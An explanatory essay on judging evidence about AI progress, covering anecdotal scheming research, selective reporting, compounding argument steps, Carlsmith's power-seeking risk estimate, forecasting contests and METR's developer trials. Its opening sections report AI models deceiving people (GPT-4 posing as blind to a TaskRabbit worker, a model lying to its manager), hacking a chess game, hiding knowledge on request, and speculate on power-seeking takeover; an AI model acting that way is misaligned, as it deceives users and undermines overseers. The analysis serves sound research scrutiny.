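Some researchers worry that AI systems may *scheme*, which means secretly and strategically pursuing goals their developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that much of the evidence for scheming relied on anecdotes, and compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

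The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird", apparently a new phrase for a new object. Researchers tended to record the most impressive signs without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's famous sequence of 16 signs was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange.

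Summerfield and colleagues see a similar problem in a well-known story about GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model. The full transcript isn't public, so outsiders can't check what other hints the model received.

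Counting how often a behavior occurs can separate strong claims from weak ones. One study claimed that two models often cheated at chess by hacking the game. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the figure for DeepSeek R1 was 8%. The study also counted some unexpected moves as hacking, although the model may just have been playing badly.

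They also object that many experiments lacked a suitable comparison. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. This shows that models can hide what they know when told to, but not that they would do so on their own.

Some anecdotes are defensible because a single case can show that a behaviour is possible. In an experiment on insider trading, a model sometimes lied to its manager. The researchers described this as proof that the behaviour can occur and declined to estimate how likely it was. Rare behaviour can also matter a great deal in safety research, since something a model does once in 10,000 conversations will happen often if millions of people use it. But an anecdote can't show whether the rate is one in 10,000 or one in ten, and those rates might call for very different precautions.

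Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is unlikely in future systems. Their review covers work up to mid-2025, so it can't be used to judge what later models do. They say that their criticisms don't apply to every study and that good practice is already common. But the review itself also relies on examples, and a count like the one Bean and colleagues made would show how widespread the faults are.

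### What makes selected evidence useful again

If a company told us how many attempts it made, we could discount a success correctly, but that number alone wouldn't make the success much stronger evidence. If we know only that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded, the likelihood ratio is still 1.14.

The number of successes is far more useful. If a system's success rate is either 80% or 10%, nine or more successes in 20 attempts favour the 80% rate, and fewer favour the 10% rate. Sixteen successes would favour the 80% rate by hundreds of billions to one. In practice, doubts about whether the attempts were fair and independent would matter long before the odds became that extreme.

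The number of attempts sometimes reveals the failures too. If a company always stops at its first success, a success on the third attempt means that the first two failed. The probability of this sequence is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 for X and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 for Y, which favours Y by about 2.5 to 1. Knowing that the success came on the third attempt therefore makes it bad news for the company's system, even though the success looked like good news on its own.

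Fixing the list of tasks in advance, as the bet on image generators did, prevents people from choosing tasks after seeing the results. A fixed list also brings the situation closer to Milgrom's first model, because everyone knows which results should exist and can treat a missing one as a bad sign. However, developers can train for the tasks on a public list, so it is often best to fix the list but keep the exact tasks secret until the test. Whoever writes the list can still favour one side, for example by including only short chores in a test of household robots.

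Publishing failures helps readers judge which tasks a system can handle, as well as how reliable it is. If a robot failed in four of 20 attempts, it matters whether the failures were scattered across different objects or all involved glass. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who describe a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions of models, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

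All these remedies work only if outsiders can trust the count. A company can practise in private before the official 20 attempts, or run the test elsewhere and submit only a model that did well. An independent tester can prevent some of this by running the whole list itself and publishing every result. ARC Prize did much of this with Astra. Its table allowed journalists to correct the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, but ARC Prize could not control which number people repeated.

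## Arguments assembled from many small true facts

An argument can mislead even when nobody has hidden anything. Suppose someone points out that an AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an image generator drew all five scenes in Alexander's bet, and a robot folded more than 850 napkins in a day. They conclude that general AI, which could do nearly any mental work a person can, is two or three years away. A sceptic replies that the top model misread half the clocks in a test, ChatGPT removed the wrong leg from a spider, and OpenAI changed five results in a launch announcement, and concludes that AI progress is mostly hype.

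All six facts are true, and a listener who checked them might be impressed by whichever list came first. But the successes don't imply any date, and the failures don't show how fast anything is improving. Each speaker has left out several steps needed to reach the conclusion.

### Stray details and the cost of explaining them

Philosophers who study conspiracy theories have examined arguments built from small facts. In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of a historical event by the actions of a small group working in secret. He says conspiracy theorists rely mainly on *errant data*, details that the accepted account leaves unexplained or seems to rule out.

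His main example is the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Conspiracy theorists pointed to early news reports that the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) had received a warning, and claimed that none of its staff were in the building. The official account didn't explain this. They also asked why Timothy McVeigh, supposedly a capable ringleader, had fled in a car without number plates. A popular theory held that the ATF knew of the plot, bungled its attempt to stop it and then framed McVeigh, who had played only a minor part. This theory explains the stray details as well as the explosion.

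Conspiracy theories are attractive because we normally prefer a theory that explains more. Keeley objects that even the best possible theory shouldn't fit all the available data, because some of the data are false. For example, early news reports are often wrong, so a theory that explains every one of them is probably explaining some mistakes. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) adds that these theories also tend to contradict some data or leave some unexplained, so they rarely explain more than their rivals.

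Someone who believes that a company has secretly built general AI can use that belief to explain a researcher's resignation, a delayed product and an executive's odd remark. Each of these also has an ordinary explanation. The secret would explain all three, but the believer would then have to explain why the company is still hiring programmers.

Keeley thinks the problem with conspiracy theories is how much distrust they require as time passes. When the FBI investigated the bombing and reported no ATF plot, believers had to add the FBI to the conspiracy, and then the journalists who had found nothing either. Each addition makes the theory less believable and undermines the institutions that believers rely on for almost everything else they know. Keeley doesn't share the common complaint that the trouble with conspiracy theories is that they can't be proved false. President Nixon really did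 obstruct the Watergate investigation, and an investigator who insisted on a theory that was easy to test might have given up too early.

This test applies to both sides of the argument about AI. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that a public benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. But if the sceptic also dismisses tests with secret questions, results from independent testers and the improvement reported by Davis, a long-standing critic, more and more people have to be mistaken or dishonest. Someone who believes in a secret general AI has to assume that a whole company is keeping quiet, and Keeley argues that large organisations leak too much for that.

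Keeley also admits that no set of criteria separates good conspiracy theories from bad ones in advance. Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair have every feature on his list of warning signs, and people were right to believe in both. Other philosophers, called particularists, argue that we have to judge each theory on its own evidence, and that real past conspiracies can make a new theory more credible. Scientists investigate errant data too, and have sometimes overturned an accepted theory by doing so. So collecting small facts is fine, but people make several different mistakes when they combine them.

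### Chains, piles and searches

In a *chain*, every step has to hold for the conclusion to follow. If a chain has six steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or 26%. For the conclusion to be 80% likely, each step would need to be about 96% likely. People tend to judge the steps one at a time, and a step that is 80% likely feels safe.

The chance that every step in an argument holds is never higher than the chance that its least likely step holds, because multiplying by another probability can't raise the product. If five steps are each 99% likely and the last is 20% likely, the chance that they all hold is about 19%. Adding fifty more facts in support of the first five could raise it only to 20%. In long arguments, most of the evidence often supports steps that nobody disputes, which makes the arguments look far better supported than they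 are.

In a *pile*, each fact supports the conclusion directly, so one can turn out wrong without ruining the argument. The likelihood ratios multiply as long as the facts are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one fact doesn't make the others more or less likely. Ten independent facts, each with a weak ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Someone who started at 10% should then be 87% confident.

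If the ten facts are ten reports of one fact, the combined ratio stays near 1.5, and the same person should move only from 10% to 14%. Five articles about each of two separate announcements would have a combined ratio of 1.5², or 2.25, and raise 10% to 20%. Such repetition is easy to miss, as Enke and Zimmermann found when they gave people averages that all included the same number.

Separate reports can share a cause. If a company buys a large set of training problems and its model then improves on four benchmarks, all four improvements are real, but together they are closer to one piece of evidence about AI in general than to four. The three Meta studies on how text helps with images are similar because they shared some researchers and data.

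In a *search*, someone looks through many details for ones that fit an idea. If 1,000 details each have a 5% chance of fitting by luck, about 50 will fit even if the idea is false, and anywhere from about 36 to 64 would be unsurprising. A reader who sees only the fits may mistake them for a pile of evidence. If the reader gave each fit a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplied the ratios, 50 fits would appear to favour the idea by more than 600 million to one.

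The misses can reverse that result. A ratio of 1.5 means that a detail with a 5% chance of fitting if the idea is false has a 7.5% chance if it is true. A true idea should therefore have produced about 75 fits among 1,000 details. Each miss is very weak evidence against the idea, with a ratio of 0.925 / 0.95, or 0.974, but there are 950 misses. Together, the 50 fits and 950 misses count against the idea by about 160 to one.

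An argument assembled from many small true facts can be as selective as a salesman's evidence, even when nobody is trying to persuade. Someone who spends a year reading AI news with a theory in mind will remember the stories that fit it and forget most of the others. They could then sincerely describe the stories they remember as overwhelming evidence.

We can tell a chain from a pile by asking what would happen if one of the facts were false. The chain would fail, but the pile would only get a little weaker. For a search, we need to know how many details the person looked at, and often the person doesn't know either.

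### When splitting a claim into stages misleads

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain corrects for overconfidence, but it can also make an estimate far too low. Yudkowsky called this the *multiple stage fallacy*. One of his examples was a forecast by Nate Silver that split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Six stages at even odds give a 1.6% chance, but Trump won the nomination.

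The stages weren't independent, because a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than he seemed. Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance of being strong and a 70% chance of being weak, and that strong candidates pass each stage 95% of the time while weak ones pass 30% of the time. His chance of passing the first stage is about 50%. Using 50% for all six stages gives him about a 1.5% chance of passing them all. The correct answer is 0.3 × 0.95⁶ + 0.7 × 0.3⁶, or 22%, because nearly everyone who passes the first few stages is strong.

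Yudkowsky also objected that an event may happen in more than one way, so a stage on the list may not be necessary. He added that people avoid extreme probabilities. If a claim is 90% likely and someone divides it into 20 stages, the stages must average about 99.5%. A cautious person who says 95% for each will end up at 36%, so a sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages.

Yudkowsky's most scathing example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work, meaning whether future technology could revive people frozen after death. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman says that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages going well, and that he saw only one realistic route to revival. He concedes that it is very hard to imagine how much one would have learned by the time several unlikely stages had succeeded. In his first version,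 he had also mistakenly let the categories of "other" problems add up to a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman still thinks staged estimates are a good method. Businesses use them to predict how many people will complete each step toward a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure. He gives no data, and a business can measure each step many times, which nobody can do for cryonics. But he is right that Yudkowsky's two examples can't show how staged estimates usually perform, because Yudkowsky chose ones he thought had gone wrong.

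People can make the opposite mistake by listing many ways for something to happen. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true chance of each is 1%, that falls to under 10%. Someone who is reluctant to say "1%" will overestimate the chance that at least one route succeeds, for the same reason that they underestimate the chance of a long chain of steps.

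### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces what humanity could achieve in the long run. The paper splits the estimate into steps and gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

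| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building versions that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive versions that would | 40% | 21% |
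| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result of about 5% is very sensitive to the numbers in the middle column. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points changes it to 12%, and lowering each by ten changes it to 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave results from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

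Carlsmith himself listed the dangers of the multiple stage fallacy. To allow for other routes to catastrophe, he suggested that the total should perhaps be a percentage point or two higher. He also tried a version with three steps, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only a weak check, since he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between versions. He also pointed out that a shorter argument can hide conditions that a longer one would reveal.

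Nate Soares, another researcher on AI risk, calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He also objects to how Carlsmith structures the argument, with catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. He gives three similar steps probabilities of about 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

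The two men each multiply three numbers, and one gets 5% while the other gets 77%, so the number of stages can't be the main reason they disagree. They roughly agree on whether the technology will exist by 2070, but they are very far apart on whether making it safe will be much harder than making something that merely looks safe, and on what would happen next. Writing out the steps showed where an argument between them would be worth having, though it didn't produce a reliable probability.

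Carlsmith expects his judgement to be distorted in ways he can't fully correct, even by adjusting the steps, because most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. His estimate for every step in the table could therefore be too high, and those errors would multiply as well. He also suspects that detailed pictures of the future like this one usually turn out to be wrong.

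### Whether belief in general AI is a conspiracy theory

Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* in *MIT Technology Review*, compares belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a conspiracy theory. He sees in it magical thinking, a search for hidden truths and a longing to transcend ordinary life, much as in a religion. He argues that the myth serves the financial interests of powerful technology companies and diverts enormous amounts of money and talent from more concrete problems. He also argues that it distorts the public's picture of AI's real risks and encourages complacency, since people may expect AGI to solve problems that they should be working on now.

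Keeley's definition of a conspiracy theory excludes the belief that AGI is coming soon, because the belief is a prediction rather than an explanation of a past event, and because companies pursue AGI openly. Heaven's comparison is about how people hold the belief, and it has some merit as a description of that. If hope and profit would keep the belief popular whether or not it was true, its popularity is very poor evidence for it. A newcomer should therefore give less weight to how many people in San Francisco expect AGI soon.

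The same reasoning limits what the likeness can prove. People would be about as likely to hope for transcendence, and companies to want investment, whether or not AGI were ten years away, so the likelihood ratio of these features is close to 1. They can cancel the support that popularity seemed to give, but they can't push the probability below where it stood before that support was counted. For example, thousands of years of stories about flying didn't make aeroplanes less likely.

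The comparison to conspiracy theories may also come partly from looking for similarities. Conspiracy theories have many typical features, and a writer who goes through a long list of them will find several in almost any large movement. To test whether the matches mean anything, we would have to check for the same features in what people once believed about other technologies, including ones that succeeded. If early spaceflight enthusiasts showed as many of these features as AGI enthusiasts do, the features tell us little about which predictions come true.

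The harms Heaven describes don't show that the belief is false either. If companies are spending immense sums on a prediction, that is an excellent reason to examine it. But whether the money is wasted depends on whether the prediction is right, so we can't use the waste as evidence against it.

Heaven's comparison works best against believers who never risk being wrong. Someone who replaces every missed date with a new one and stays just as confident has stopped learning from the evidence. Keeley's test applies to people who think companies are hiding AGI, since their theory requires ever more people to keep the secret. It doesn't apply to someone who expects AGI because of published trends and names a year, so we have to check that person's argument step by step.

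### A chain that ends in general AI by 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known argument of this kind in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). It runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT-2, released in 2019, had about the ability of a preschooler, and GPT-4, released in 2023, had about that of a bright high-school student.
2. Most of this improvement came from more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and changes that let models make better use of abilities they already had.
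3. These will grow by a similar amount in the four years after GPT-4. His best guess for computing power and algorithms combined is about 100,000-fold.
4. AI will therefore make another jump of the same size, which would let it do the work of an AI researcher by around 2027.
5. Those systems will automate AI research, and far more capable ones will soon follow.

Aschenbrenner claims only that the 2027 date is strikingly plausible. His first three steps have a lot of evidence behind them. Researchers can measure computing power, and they can estimate how much less of it a newer algorithm needs to reach the same score. Someone who disputes the exact growth of computing power is therefore attacking a strong part of his argument.

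The fourth step is the weakest because it treats school ages as a scale. A child who moves from preschool to high school improves at nearly everything, from reading clocks to following a story. GPT-4 was never like a high-school student in that sense, and the best models of late 2025 still had trouble with mazes and tangled lines. If the first jump wasn't a fixed distance along one scale, there is no reason to expect an equal rise in computing power to produce an "equal" second jump, which nobody has defined.

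Time horizons would make a better scale because they are based on how long tasks take people, not on comparisons with children. They also give Aschenbrenner's argument some support, since the best models' horizons on software tasks have grown from minutes to many hours since GPT-4. But that support extends only to work that resembles those tasks, because METR found far shorter horizons in some other fields.

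A defender of the argument could reply that AI only has to be good at AI research, much of which is programming, and that automated research could then deal with the remaining weaknesses. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the conclusion depend more heavily on the fifth step. The new systems would have to choose worthwhile experiments as well as code them, and would still need computers to run them. Research might also do little to improve AI at tasks such as household chores, where robots lack data from the physical world.

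The trends in the third step are also less independent than they look. Computing power and algorithms both depend on investment, since the same companies pay for the chips and the researchers. If investors lost patience, progress in both would probably slow in the same year, so someone who treats the two trends as separate reasons for confidence is counting continued investment twice.

### A chain that ends in hype

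Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes a *Noema* essay by James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork. He observes that the people who predict superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) most loudly are the ones building it. He says the forecast comes from "particular corridors of power" and has very little to do with scientific consensus. He warns that once people accept such AI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it, and a small group of technologists gets to decide everyone's future.

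The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, adds that the people most vocal about AI's existential risks have done as much as anyone to speed the industry up. Put together with Heaven's point about profit, this becomes a chain that many sceptics would recognise:

1. The people who predict superintelligence most loudly are building AI.
2. They gain money and influence when others believe them.
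3. Scientists don't agree that superintelligence is coming.
4. The forecasts are therefore mainly a way to gain power.
5. AI progress is therefore mostly hype.

O'Sullivan's conclusion about power doesn't depend on the last step. If superintelligence were coming soon, it would be even more important to ask why a few companies should control it. But the inference from the fourth step to the fifth is the weakest in the argument, and readers who distrust the forecasts can easily accept it.

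Suppose AI executives would predict general AI within a few years with probability 0.95 if it was that close, and 0.90 if it wasn't. Their predictions then have a likelihood ratio of 1.06, so someone who gave general AI a 20% chance before hearing them should move to 21%. A listener who had been taking the executives at their word should drop back to about 20%. Going lower would require evidence about the technology, which the executives' motives don't provide.

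The AI Now Institute describes people who warn about a technology while speeding it up. They may not believe their own warnings, or they may believe them and think it is safer to build the technology themselves than to leave it to a rival. Their behaviour is therefore some evidence about their sincerity, but much weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do.

The word "hype" also covers two claims, that companies exaggerate and that little has improved. Companies often do exaggerate, but that doesn't imply that little has improved. The mismatched comparison between GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model exaggerated Astra's gain, but a sceptic who considered only that flaw would have missed most of the progress.

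The third step cites a lack of consensus among scientists, but their disagreement counts equally against being sure that superintelligence is coming and being sure that it isn't.

A better argument that AI progress is hype would leave out who benefits and start from results the companies don't control, such as repeated failures on tests with secret questions or benchmark improvements that disappear in ordinary work. Some evidence of this kind exists, but some of it, including Davis's second round of image requests, counts against the claim of hype.

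## Checking the inference with forecasts and field trials

Enthusiasts and sceptics can both find true facts to fit a conclusion they have already reached, but a forecaster has to make a prediction before the results exist. Someone who writes in January that the best score on a named test will be 60% by December can't later switch to a test that suits them better, and a score of either 40% or 80% would count against them.

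Forecasts still leave some room for selection, because whoever writes the questions chooses the benchmarks and readers can quote only the forecasts they like. When a forecast is loosely worded, people can also disagree about whether it came true. In January, the AI blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published a prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a series of news stories about AI proving theorems, the blogger decided that the prediction had clearly failed, then looked more closely and found the case less clear.

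### A contest from 2021

In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group set up a contest to predict what the best scores on four benchmarks would be each June from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on a site called Hypermind competed for prizes. These were their predictions for the first year.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
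| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters also gave a range for each result that they thought had a 90% chance of containing it. Both text results fell outside their ranges. Video progress was slightly faster than expected, while progress in resisting altered pictures was slower.

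The prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting team a high hourly rate to predict MATH scores, and the team gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026. Luck made the miss somewhat larger, because the record-breaking result came out on the day the forecasts fell due.

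Forecasters can learn from such misses. In July 2022, Steinhardt published predictions for the following June, and both text results fell well within his range. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right that time, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A larger set of graded forecasts comes from an AI Digest survey that asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table uses results that Epoch AI published. The last column divides the actual rise by the rise the median forecaster expected.

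| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result | Share of expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
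| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

AI matched human performance on OSWorld. The forecasters' miss on revenue looks somewhat worse than it was, because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, so it still grew almost fivefold in a year.

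*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development, included predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress averaged about 65% of the predicted pace, with large differences between measures. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. *AI 2027* also predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise.

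The 65% also depends on choices the graders made after they knew the results. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. METR's time horizons grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether the comparison uses the scenario's underlying model or the graph its creators published, which contained an error. AI Futures Project discloses all these figures, but someone who wanted to call progress fast or slow could quote an accurate number for either.

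The group then used its 65% pace to estimate when the rest of the scenario might happen. It put the stage originally set in 2027 between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both estimates assume that a pace averaged over benchmarks, revenue and computing power also applies to automated research, which is an inference from some fields to another.

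Recent expert forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with strong records of predicting events). In late 2025 it asked for forecasts of the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

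A reader of that analysis pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous leading models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast was still much too low, though AI as a whole had improved less than the jump from one problem to five suggests.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons became outdated almost as quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May, when the longest task a model could complete 80% of the time took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

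The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours in five and a half months, so their forecast implies a drastic slowdown. METR's next few measurements should soon show whether progress is following the trend or slowing as the experts forecast, provided METR's tasks are long enough to measure such models.

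### Whether a surprise in one field predicts surprises in others

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether faster-than-forecast AI progress in mathematics makes faster-than-forecast progress in robotics more likely. The graded forecasts offer only hints, which mostly suggest that a surprise in one field tells us little about progress in dissimilar fields.

In the AI Digest survey, forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, even though models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. Correlated scores therefore don't guarantee that forecasts will err in the same direction. Some misses also had causes unrelated to ability. Many people underestimated Cybench partly because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking, an assumption that has no bearing on progress in mathematics.

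*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts. The forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, because underestimates of benchmark scores roughly offset overestimates of computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto saw no obvious common cause behind the biggest surprises. Some questions were only loosely related to AI, such as those about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

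A 2022 forecasting tournament also covered fields outside computing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on three text benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts in the field gave 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, however. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

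All four AI surprises in that tournament were in text and mathematics. Better language models could have caused all of them, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Together with Steinhardt's contest, they suggest that a surprise on one text test gives forecasters reason to expect surprises on similar tests, but little reason to revise a forecast about altered pictures or carbon capture.

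A proper study would record where each result fell within the range forecasters gave, since a ten-point miss means more when the range is narrow. It would also check whether results in different fields tended to fall on the same side of their forecasts in the same year. Four or five benchmarks a year are far too few for this, and nearly all the existing forecasts are about software.

### Developers working with and without AI

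Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score would not establish how AI affects real work. Field trials can measure that effect directly by randomly giving some people or tasks access to AI and comparing their results with the rest.

METR ran a field trial with 16 experienced developers between February and June 2025. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, most of which they expected to take an hour or two, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Both the developers and outside experts expected AI to save time. METR (2026), which reviews the trial and a follow-up, estimates that AI made tasks take 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

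The trial randomized when developers could use AI, so it is good evidence that AI slowed these developers down on these projects. A reader could easily have predicted a large time saving instead, because the best models of the time had time horizons of about an hour. Those horizons are based on how long tasks take people new to the code, whereas the developers in the trial knew their projects well, which left less for AI to add. The trial did not measure the effect of AI on beginners or the effect of later tools.

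METR began the follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI now appeared to cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers these results unreliable because developers had become less willing to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

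An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of tasks could change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on each of seven tasks and nine hours on each of the other three, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 69.5, a saving of about 30%. If the developer enters only the seven tasks with small savings in the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

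METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, puts the speed-up between 5% and 25% depending on the context. The analyst chose some assumptions that favoured high values to explore the effect of the missing tasks, so 25% isn't a best guess.

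The first trial did improve a forecast, however. AI Futures Project explains that it wrote *AI 2027* before METR published the trial, and so overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Part of the forecast's error therefore came from a wrong starting point rather than slow progress.

### From help with a step to a finished result

Laboratory work is a harder test of AI's usefulness because a person has to carry out written advice by hand. In a trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a sequence of biology procedures. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

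These percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial can rule out a very large benefit but not a moderate one. If language models had doubled the completion rate from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would have missed the difference about four times in five.

The AI Digest forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical and biological risk to "high" during 2025. OpenAI did raise it, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 meets the standard for that rating, which is giving meaningful help to people with basic training. This doesn't contradict the trial, which used models from mid-2025 and counted finished laboratory work instead of judging the quality of the help.

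Software has its own distance between a step and a result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised releases of finished software. Activity can grow without more useful work, since developers may write longer code or split a job into smaller pieces. Even when coding really does get faster, the rest of the job can hold up a release. If coding takes a share s of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it k times faster, then

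speed-up of releases = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If coding takes 30% of the time needed for a release and AI makes it three times faster, releases speed up by a factor of 1.25. Even instant coding would raise that only to 1.43, unless AI also helped with design, testing and agreeing on what to build. Counting lines of code would therefore overstate the modest improvement for customers waiting for the product.

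All of these trials tested models that companies have since replaced. If horizons double every four months, a trial published a year after its tests describes models with an eighth of the current horizon. Age weakens a disappointing result more than an encouraging one, because a newer model may succeed where an older one failed but will seldom be less useful. The 19% slowdown METR measured is still good evidence that benchmark scores can mislead, though it now reveals little about how current tools affect developers.

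### Choosing what to compare with

A *base rate* is how often something has happened in similar past cases, and a *reference class* is the set of cases we count as similar. Using a base rate keeps a vivid new fact from determining the whole estimate. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts did much better than one person's forecast.

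The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the industry, graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions about AI. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. This base rate comes from predictions that one group found interesting enough to publish, so it can't be applied directly to a claim about robots several years away.

Household robots are hard to forecast because they resemble two kinds of technology that forecasters have misjudged in opposite directions. Forecasters have often expected too little on AI benchmarks, but they expected too much of the climate technologies, which, like robots, somebody has to build and maintain. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* that companies can copy software but have to manufacture robots, so factories and parts would still limit production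 even after a leap in ability.

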